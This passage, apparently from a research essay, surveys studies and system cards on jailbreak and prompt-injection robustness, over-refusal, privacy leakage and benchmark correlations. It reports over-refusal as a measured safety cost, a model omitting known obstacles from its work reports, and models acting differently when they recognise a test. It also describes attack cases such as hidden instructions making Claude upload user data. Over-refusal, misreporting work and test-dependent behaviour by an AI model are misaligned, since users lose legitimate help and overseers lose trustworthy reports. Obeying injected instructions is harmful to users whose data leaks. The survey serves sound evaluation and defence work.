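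where *x* is a request, *g* adds something irrelevant, and *f* is the model's response. *Consistency training* teaches a model to meet this requirement.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model. A frozen copy sees a plain question, while the copy in training sees the same question with an addition such as "THE ANSWER IS C." The copy in training writes a reply, and for each word the method calculates

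difference = ln(probability in the copy being trained) − ln(probability in the frozen copy).

Training reduces the difference between the log probabilities that the two copies of the model assign to a word. Suppose the copy in training gives the word "C" a probability of 50%, while the frozen copy, whose prompt lacks the hint, gives it 5%. The difference is ln 10, or about 2.3, so training makes the first copy less likely to output "C". For jailbreaks, the frozen copy receives the plain harmful request, which it refuses, and the copy in training receives the disguised version.

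In an older form of consistency training, the frozen copy writes all its answers in advance and the other copy learns to reproduce them. The table compares the two forms, with results averaged over three models for each problem. The jailbreaks came from a fixed set based on 100 harmful requests that the models had not seen in training.

| Failure | Untrained | Older method | New method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
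| Choosing the user's wrong answer | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Complying with a jailbreak | 35% | 1% | 0.3% |

Han and colleagues also trained an attacker against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on about 1% of requests or fewer under the new method. The paper reports the average success rate under the older method as 13% in one place and 5% in another, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

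On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the older method stopped jailbreaks about as well as the new one but made the model refuse harmless requests much more often. It also reduced the model's scores on three tests of general ability to single digits, while the new method preserved much more of this ability.

Han's group also used the new method to teach models to mention hazards unprompted, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to a toddler. One of the three models then scored 0.81 on similar but harmless questions, down from 0.89, partly because it refused some of them.

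A user who suggests a wrong answer is usually just mistaken, so resisting the suggestion is a form of error resistance. The experiments therefore show that one method can improve both jailbreak resistance and one kind of error resistance. But Han and colleagues trained for the two separately, with different data. They did not report whether training against flattery also stopped jailbreaks, so the method's success at both is not evidence that the two have a common cause.

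*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to other problems, including attacks that supply the beginning of the model's own reply.

Consistency training also depends on knowing what is irrelevant. A nurse who tells the assistant that the answer is C may be right, and her message may contain a fact that the original question left out. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that the training makes models follow hints less often but doesn't teach them which hints deserve attention. According to the essay on self-consistency, consistency training can also increase flattery in models built for such tests.

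### Ranking instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) propose a different common cause in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argue that jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract the system prompt all exploit models that give every instruction the same authority. Their remedy is to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above web pages and other material the model retrieves. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

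GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on two kinds of example. When the instructions were compatible, such as a request for a poem and a request to write it in Spanish, the model learned to follow both. When they conflicted, it learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible. The comparison model had the same general training without these examples.

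The training improved results on every main safety test, by up to 63% for protecting the system prompt. It also improved resistance, by up to 34%, to three kinds of attack that Wallace and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training: jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than web browsing. This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than consistency training provides, because a single round of training helped against attacks it did not include.

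The training somewhat increased over-refusal. The trained model did almost as well as the comparison model on most harmless requests, but worse on two tests designed to look like attacks. One consisted of innocent questions about the system prompt, and the other of harmless requests placed inside the wording of known jailbreaks.

Later versions use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies instead of giving it replies to copy. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason, before answering, about how the system prompt and the user's message relate. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), also from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues consider that approach more likely to make models refuse harmless requests. They also consider its training attacks too weak, because the attacks stay the same throughout training.

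In the paper's own method, a second model keeps inventing new attacks on the model being trained. The tasks are simple enough for a short program to grade, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. Jailbreaks are left out because a program can't reliably judge them. Some tasks penalize needless refusals. For example, the model may be given a password and told that it isn't confidential.

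They applied this to GPT-5-Mini. In the table, higher is better.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resisting prompt injection, OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Resisting prompt injection and similar conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Keeping the answer to a mathematics problem secret | 96% | 99% |
| Avoiding unsafe replies, with safety rules in the system prompt | 93.4% | 99.3% |
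| Answering harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| Winning a comparison with an older OpenAI model, o1 | 71% | 66% |

OpenAI calls the mathematics test "Tutor Jailbreak", although it measures whether the model reveals a secret. A researcher who sorted tests by name would count it as a test of jailbreak resistance rather than data-leakage resistance.

Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving out the training tasks meant to reduce over-refusal. The average safety score rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness on the same kind of conversation fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Over-refusal thus depends partly on what the training includes. Kim and Kim also reduced it by omitting the statement of refusal from the example answers used in safety training, with no consistent loss of safety on jailbreak-style tests.

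The training reduced successful attacks but did not eliminate them. Guo's group hired 127 people to attack the models and paid bounties for success. The attackers broke GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks before the training and on 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second check screened the replies. An attacking model that learned from its failures also improved steadily against the trained version.

The hierarchy's effect also depends on the instructions it protects. In Guo's safety tests, the improvement came when the system prompt contained written safety rules, because a harmful request then conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction. In the hospital example, ranking instructions could stop the assistant from obeying the line planted in Thursday's letter. It would help less with Wednesday's stranger if the rule was to share results with ward doctors, because the assistant could follow that rule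 and still believe the stranger's claim to be a ward doctor.

### Shared remedies and conflicts

The experiments support different conclusions for different pairs of properties.

| Pair | Result | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance and secrecy of instructions | Shared remedy, from one round of training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5-Mini |
| Jailbreak resistance and resistance to users' mistaken suggestions | Same method, but separate training | 4 to 30 billion weights |
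| Truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests | Conflict in some interventions, avoidable in further training | 7 and 8 billion weights |
| Refusal of harmful requests and resistance to training-data extraction | Conflict or benefit, depending on the defence and model | 1 to 8 billion weights |
| Correct answers to misspelled questions and leakage resistance | No direct test in these experiments | None |

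Leakage resistance appears in two rows with different results because the secrets are in different places. The instruction hierarchy can protect a password in the system prompt, since both the password and the instruction to keep it secret are in the model's context. It has no obvious way to remove an e-mail address that the model memorized during training. Evidence that a remedy protects one kind of secret is therefore weak evidence that it protects the other.

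None of these experiments retrained a leading model of late 2026. GPT-5-Mini comes closest, but Guo and colleagues don't report testing it for training-data extraction or for accuracy on misspelled or incomplete questions. The experiments don't show whether strengthening refusals makes frontier models leak more memorized data, or whether training them against flattery also stops jailbreaks. Developers may have tested this privately, but outsiders generally can't, because the tests require retraining the model and comparing it with an otherwise identical copy.

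## Comparisons across many models

Outsiders can test a leading company's model alongside a hundred others and see whether the models that resist jailbreaks also make fewer errors and leak less data. DecodingTrust, a set of tests published in 2023, was the forerunner of this approach. It covered adversarial wording, unusual inputs and privacy, but it concentrated on OpenAI's GPT models, and measuring a correlation across models requires many more.

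Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (August 2026), in *aiXamine*, reported results for 121 models on 46 tests, some of them taken from DecodingTrust. They combined the tests into nine scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Three of the scores cover fairness, false statements and the security of generated code. The other six bear more directly on the three properties:

- **Jailbreak robustness:** refusing harmful requests in disguise.
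- **Safety alignment:** responding safely to harmful or toxic prompts, most of them undisguised.
- **Over-refusal:** answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A high score means that the model refuses few of them.
- **Distribution shift:** recognizing whether a text is positive or negative after someone has added typos or rewritten it in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible.
- **Adversarial wording:** answering simple language questions that someone has reworded to cause mistakes.
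- **Privacy:** withholding personal details and judging when it is appropriate to share them.

### How closely the scores are related

A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship. Its square is the *shared variance*, the proportion of the differences between models on one score that a straight-line prediction from the other score accounts for. A correlation can also be turned into a bet. Pick two models at random and take the one with the higher first score. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that it also has the higher second score is

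1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

That is 50% for unrelated scores and 77% when *r* = 0.75.

| Scores compared | Correlation | 95% interval | Shared variance | Chance that the better model on one is better on the other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial wording and distribution shift | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 56% | 77% |
| Privacy and safety alignment | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.54 | 14% | 62% |
| Jailbreak robustness and over-refusal | −0.39 | −0.54 to −0.20 | 15% | 37% |
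| Privacy and the other eight scores, average size | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 2% | 54%, or 46% if negative |

The negative correlation means that models which resist jailbreaks tend to refuse more harmless requests. Deniz and colleagues call this a "safety tax". The correlation accounts for only 15% of the variance, and some models resist jailbreaks while refusing far fewer harmless requests than others.

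For privacy, six of the eight correlations were too small to distinguish from zero. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the eight average 0.13, but chance alone would produce an average of about 0.07 if the 121 models were independent and there were no real relationships. Without safety alignment, the other seven correlations average about 0.09, which is barely above the chance level.

### Models that are strong on one and weak on another

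Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 99.5 on jailbreaks and 48.4 on privacy. GPT-4o had the opposite pattern, with 51.4 on jailbreaks and 91.1 on privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on both (98.5 and 78.7), and Gemma3-4B had low scores of 49.2 and 51.2. All four combinations of high and low scores therefore occur among models that people use.

Deniz and colleagues published the full scores of 42 models. Across these, the correlation between jailbreak robustness and privacy is −0.37, but that negative correlation depends on five Qwen3.5 models, which all scored about 99 on jailbreaks and between 48 and 54 on privacy. Without them, the correlation is 0.08. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of −0.61 to −0.08 for all 42 models, but it assumes that the models are independent, and these five share a developer and much of their training. The scores are therefore weak evidence that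 the two properties conflict.

| Scores compared | All 42 models | Without the five Qwen3.5 models | Without two distilled models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreak robustness and privacy | −0.37 | 0.08 | −0.37 |
| Jailbreak robustness and distribution shift | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial wording and distribution shift | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

(The five are those with at least 4 billion weights. The two distilled models had by far the lowest scores for distribution shift.)

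Jailbreak robustness has no dependable relationship with either privacy or distribution shift in these data, since a relationship can appear or disappear depending on whether a few related models are included. The link between adversarial wording and distribution shift is more dependable, since it weakens but doesn't disappear without the two distilled models.

### A collapse after distillation

The two outliers are distilled models, meaning they were trained on the output of a stronger model, in this case DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. One of them has the same architecture as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

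| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-distilled version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarial wording | 56.9 | 2.6 |
| Distribution shift | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Privacy | 78.6 | 73.5 |
| Over-refusal | 90.3 | 89.2 |

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing stage of training. Distillation often has two stages. The student first learns to reproduce texts that the teacher wrote. It then writes its own texts, and training moves its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. The second stage requires both models to divide text into the same units, but R1 and these students divide it differently. The first stage alone trains the student to put nearly all its probability on the teacher's exact wording. Deniz and colleagues argue that this makes the student's decisions so abrupt that a small change in the input can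 flip the answer.

The R1-distilled Llama's internal activity on 50 adversarial prompts had an average similarity of 0.09 to the original model's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A version distilled by another method, which includes the corrective stage, had an average similarity of 0.83.

This shows that R1 distillation changed the model a great deal, but not that it made the model's decisions abrupt. Abrupt decisions also wouldn't explain scores this low. Blindly guessing whether a text is positive or negative would be right about half the time, yet the distilled model scored 10.0 on distribution shift, where no attacker chose the inputs to fool it. Many of its replies may have been unusable, because reasoning models often write at length before they answer and the tests cut replies off at 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments). Another R1-distilled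 model, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 on adversarial wording, so the missing stage alone can't cause a collapse.

### Capability as a hidden driver

General capability may explain some of these correlations, as it did for the invented models P, Q, R and S. If capability is the only connection between two scores, their correlation is the product of their correlations with capability. For example, two scores that each correlated at 0.87 with capability would correlate at about 0.75 with each other, which matches the correlation between the scores for adversarial wording and distribution shift. Those two scores also share a task, judging whether a text is positive or negative.

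Greater capability can also move scores in opposite directions. Between the smallest Qwen3.5 model and the 27-billion-parameter one, jailbreak robustness rose from 54.5 to 99.5 while privacy fell from 65.9 to 48.4. A larger model may recognize more disguised requests but may also have memorized more text.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined this problem for AI agents, using results from 18 models on several safety tests and on tests of general capability. More capable models tended to be better at resisting prompt injection but worse at refusing harmful tasks. The median correlation between different safety tests was only 0.22. When the analysis used the models' ranks instead of their raw scores, it found no common factor distinguishable from what random data would produce.

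### What the privacy score measures

The privacy score is the average of four tests. One checks whether the model declines requests for personal details such as home addresses, with and without a reminder about privacy. Another compares the model's and people's judgements about sharing information. The other two prompt the model to complete e-mail addresses from the Enron collection, and names, dates and places from European court records.

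| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Declining requests for personal details | 98.8 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 47.7 |
| Agreeing with people's judgements | 82.7 | 81.4 | 85.7 | 55.2 |
| Not revealing e-mail addresses | 96.3 | 10.0 | 46.8 | 12.0 |
| Not revealing details from court records | 86.7 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 78.5 |
| Privacy score | 91.1 | 69.4 | 78.7 | 48.4 |

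Deniz and colleagues report that privacy scores fell from one generation to the next in five of seven model families, with the largest drop, 21.7 points, from GPT-4o to "GPT-5". The model they tested as "GPT-5" was GPT-5 Mini, so this result compares a full-size model with a small one. Nearly all of the drop comes from the e-mail test.

That test doesn't isolate memorization. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 91.5 when asked directly for an address and 2.0 when the prompt first showed it five examples. The model had memorized the same data both times, so the difference must come from how it responded to the prompt. Some correct answers may also be guesses based on a person's name, as with the Enron test that Meng and colleagues used.

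Qwen3.5-27B scored low for different reasons. It often supplied personal details on request, and its judgements correlated only weakly with people's (it scored 55.2 on a scale where 50 means no correlation, which is a correlation of about 0.10). A hospital worried about leaks of memorized patient records would learn little from the overall score.

The mixture may also explain the exception in the correlations. Refusing raises a model's score on both safety alignment and the test about personal details, so the two scores would be related even if aligned models had memorized just as much as others. The correlation of 0.38 is therefore weak evidence that safety training protects training data.

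### A second large comparison

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. They used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. A single ability explained 47% of the variance but fitted the data poorly, while three explained 77%.

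The three are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were again worse at answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. These correlations are much stronger than the −0.39 in *aiXamine*, although the tests here mostly used harmful requests without elaborate attacks. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

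Truthfulness here largely means correctly answering questions that invite common misconceptions. This is close to error resistance, so the result supports treating refusal and correctness as separate. But the category names are loose, since one of the two "truthfulness" benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. None of the eight benchmarks was designed to measure leaks of training data, so the study can't confirm the results for privacy.

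### Whether jailbreak resistance is one thing

The comparisons so far use a single number for jailbreak resistance. Deniz and colleagues divided each test into categories, such as types of attack, and measured the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst categories. For jailbreaks the average gap was 47.0 points, compared with 13.6 for distribution shift.

If models rank differently on different tests, that is better evidence of several abilities than a large gap between scores on the tests. A gap could arise from a single ability if one test is harder, just as a single mathematical ability could explain why pupils score lower on calculus than on addition. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted.

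| Model | Fixed disguises | Encoded requests | Requests rewritten by an attacking model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.8 | 88.0 | 88 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |

Rewriting is the hardest attack for most of these models to resist, but the difficulty of the attack can't explain why Grok 4 Fast scores higher than gpt-oss-120b on encoded requests and 65 points lower on rewritten ones.

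Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, separated difficulty from ability statistically. They used the responses of 81 models to 398 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. Their basic formula for the chance that a model refuses a request is

σ(*a* × (θ − *b*)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the request's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. They then gave each model several abilities instead of one and checked how well each version predicted responses they had held back.

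Three abilities predicted results better than one in every trial. They corresponded to direct requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues explain that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized. A benchmark for refusing harmful requests therefore partly measures something closer to data leakage. Without the copyright requests, two abilities still predicted results better than one, but only slightly.

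*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and reached the opposite conclusion to Stewart and colleagues. The main pattern in the responses was more than seven times as strong as the next, which the paper takes as evidence that models refuse different kinds of harm through one shared mechanism. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because in Stewart and colleagues' data, too, models that refused one harmful topic usually refused others, apart from copyright. Whether a model refuses seems to depend less on a request's topic than on how the request is made.

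Safety training can improve resistance to one attack and weaken resistance to another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had further safety training. Within ten tries per request, an attacking model that kept rewording its prompts succeeded on 98% of the test's harmful requests against the original and 75% against the further-trained version. The ranking reversed for an attack that uses a model's weights to search for effective text, which succeeded 36% of the time against the original and 67% against the further-trained version.

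### Identical training, different weaknesses

Even two models trained in the same way can fail on different prompts. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 25 collections of training text. For each, they took three models whose main stage of training had used different random starting weights and a different order of texts. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each version answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

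Each pair of models was compared by correlating how often the two models failed to refuse each prompt, and the correlation was corrected for randomness in their replies.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | How often the most successful attack template is the same |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same main training run | 0.984 | 67% |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% |
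| Neither | 0.779 | Not reported |

Retraining a model on the same text changed its pattern of weaknesses almost as much as training it on different text. Using the same random settings hardly made the patterns more alike. They still differed between reruns, with an average correlation of 0.844, probably because tiny differences in computer arithmetic add up over a long training run.

A correlation of 0.811 still means that separate runs share most of their weaknesses. How often a model failed also depended more on the training text, which accounted for 49% of the variance, than on the run, which accounted for 32%. The overall rate of jailbreak resistance is therefore fairly stable, but which prompts work depends partly on the run, so a developer who retrains a model can't assume that the same prompt will still be the most dangerous.

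The largest of these models had 1 billion weights, and nobody has repeated the experiment on large models, where each run is far more expensive. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, giving an average failure rate of 53%, compared with 28% after a correction based on human labels. In the paper's own labels for four models, separate runs still agreed less than copies of one run.

### Judges and operating conditions

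Researchers have no agreed definition of a harmful reply, so the choice of judge affects every jailbreak score. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, gave six automatic judges the same replies and compared their verdicts with human ones. One judge counts any useful progress towards the harmful goal as a successful jailbreak, even if it appears in a story, while another requires a reasonably complete answer.

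On 400 replies that included refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The same research group made JADES and this set of replies, which may have helped it, but it also came first on another group's set of 330 replies without outright refusals. People counted 73 of those 330 as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, agreed with people on 85.5% of them, but its precision was only 64.7%, meaning that people disagreed with more than a third of the successes it reported. It also missed some successes, which partly offset the false ones, so the figures imply a success rate of about 26%, against 22% by human count. A judge's overall success rate can therefore be close to the human figure even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong.

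Deniz and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by scoring their tests with a second general-purpose judge, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. This is reassuring, but the correlation pools all nine kinds of score. Some kinds are high for almost every model and others are low, which raises the correlation. Several tests also used specialized judges instead of a general-purpose one.

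Random errors in scoring also pull correlations towards zero. If these errors made up 30% of the variance in both a jailbreak score and a privacy score, a true correlation of 0.19 would appear as 0.13. The measured correlations with privacy are weak, and the true ones could be strong only if errors made up a much larger share of the variance.

Some differences between models don't show up in the usual score. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models that refused all 100 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next word. The researchers then followed other likely wordings of the replies and added up the probability of those that turned harmful. The total averaged 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 21.1% for Mistral-7B. When the researchers disguised the requests in 18 ways and took the worst result for each, Mistral-7B did better than two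 Qwen models that had seemed much safer before.

System prompts that have nothing to do with safety can also change how often jailbreaks succeed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on seven models without a special system prompt, then repeated the same attacks after adding system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or outgoing. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%.

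No personality was reliably safe. Conscientiousness caused the 56-point rise under one attack but changed the success rates of the other two attacks on the same model by 4 points or less. In a further test with 15 role descriptions of the kind that users share, the success rate was 14% without a role and ranged from 4% to 64% with one. These were small, older models, but a hospital that gives its assistant a friendly manner would still need to repeat the jailbreak tests with that system prompt, because the published score was measured without it.

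## What deployed systems show

Benchmarks usually test a model without the filters, access rules and system prompt that a product adds. Evidence about the products comes mostly from their developers, outsiders who report flaws to them, and failures that become public.

### What the developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a report called a system card with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection in a chapter headed "Robustness", factual errors in a separate chapter, and an agent's unintended disclosures under "Alignment". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers harmful requests under safeguards, prompt injection under agentic safety, and factual errors under honesty. It has no section on the extraction of training data. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator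 Mowshowitz, the card for their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has separate parts on harmlessness, prompt injection and honesty.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol come from several such tests. The jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's separate account of how it prepared Astra for release.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusing jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks | 59% | 91.5% |
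| Resisting instructions hidden in outside material | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Injection scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeds (lower is better) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Data sent where it should not go in simulated office work (lower is better) | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Clinicians' questions, HealthBench Professional score | 60.5 | 64.7 |

Every figure improved, as one would expect either if robustness were a single property or if OpenAI had applied separate fixes in the same release. OpenAI used new training against jailbreaks, trained Astra against an automated attacker that tries prompt injections, and made other changes ranging from the choice of training text to the grading of answers.

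GPT-6.2 Astra, the next release, broke the pattern. It is compared here with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that jailbreak resistance got worse and that OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests in response. Results on most alignment tests were similar to GPT-6 Astra's, but the new model more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Developers who tried it also complained that it invented more facts, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The model ranked second in the world on a general capability index, so high capability did not prevent the decline in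 jailbreak resistance.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed too. It was the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When answering factual questions without looking anything up, it declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. Anthropic also found that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than another of its models, Opus 5, which is the weakness Wednesday's stranger relied on when posing as a ward doctor.

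### One model with different safeguards

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations can apply for access to Mythos. The two products share any training data the model memorized and any errors it makes about history, but Fable blocks requests that Mythos answers. They are a commercial counterpart to the hypothetical model S with and without refusal training.

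The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes how much refusals changed while the underlying model stayed the same. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on October 26, about three weeks before release. The group tested several variants of one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, with different safeguards. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

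Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. Some of the model's biology benchmark scores had risen and others had fallen, with no jump that might explain the missing refusals.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on where the model is working. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%.

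Those figures also show why the formula for independent tries can mislead. With a 17.8% chance per try, it predicts a 79% chance of at least one success in eight tries and near certainty in 200. The measured rate rose much more slowly, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. A hospital needs to know which kind of scenario its own assistant resembles, and it can't learn that from an average.

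GPT-5.6's failure rates also differed by route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and outside content.

Developers also change their tests. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and it warns readers not to compare scores across system cards. Its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes Astra's score more convincing. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set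 up the evaluation incorrectly.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If it makes models more careful in some tests than in others, two scores could diverge or improve together for reasons unrelated to how the model treats patients.

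### What counts as a security flaw

Companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws have to decide which failures qualify. Their rules amount to a working classification, with money attached.

Google opened a bounty programme for AI products in October 2025. It pays for attacks, including prompt injection, that make a product act on a victim's account without permission or that extract a victim's data. Google asks people to report jailbreaks and other content complaints through the feedback buttons in its products instead, saying that fixing them takes long-term work on the model. Microsoft's rules for its Copilot assistants similarly exclude prompt injection that affects only the person who carries it out, as well as answers that are merely inaccurate or offensive.

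OpenAI's original 2023 bug bounty excluded jailbreaks and false statements by the model. In 2026 it added a safety bounty that covers third-party prompt injection and data theft through agents, but it left ordinary jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. Anthropic has been more willing to pay for jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards across many forbidden questions.

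Most of these rules depend on whether an attacker can harm another user. They treat the theft of a patient's record as a security flaw, whether the thief uses a stolen password or an instruction hidden in a letter. They don't cover the father who got the wrong dose, because nobody attacked him, and they mostly don't cover the relative whom Monday's user wanted to sedate, because she never used the assistant.

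The boundary can confuse the people who apply it. In October 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger's *Claude Pirate* described how hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's account. Anthropic's reviewers first closed his report as a model-safety issue outside the bounty. The company later told him that such data theft was in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake. Both labels had some basis, because the model obeyed someone it shouldn't have and leaked the user's data as a result.

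People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker who claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity", which is a narrower claim than saying nobody has made the model break a rule.

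Because of these choices, public vulnerability databases contain many entries for injected instructions that leak data and hardly any for wrong answers. The counts reflect which failures companies accept as flaws and are a very poor guide to which failures happen most often.

### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. NPR reported the results that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

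Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. This has some support, since the company reports in its own cards that the safety instructions on its consumer site, claude.ai, improve the model's handling of harmful requests. But a question about where to vote is not a harmful request, and the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

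Anthropic had been testing for election problems. Its card for Opus 5 introduced a set of longer conversations on election integrity, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than its predecessor. Anthropic lists election integrity next to political bias, but a model could treat every candidate fairly and still direct a voter to the wrong polling place.

These chatbots gave bad answers to ordinary questions from voters, so better resistance to jailbreaks or prompt injection would not have helped. The obvious remedy for outdated answers is to let the chatbot look things up. Fable 5.1, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so it needs outside material to learn that a polling place moved in September. But somebody can hide instructions in any page the chatbot reads, so looking things up also exposes it to prompt injection.

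### EchoLeak

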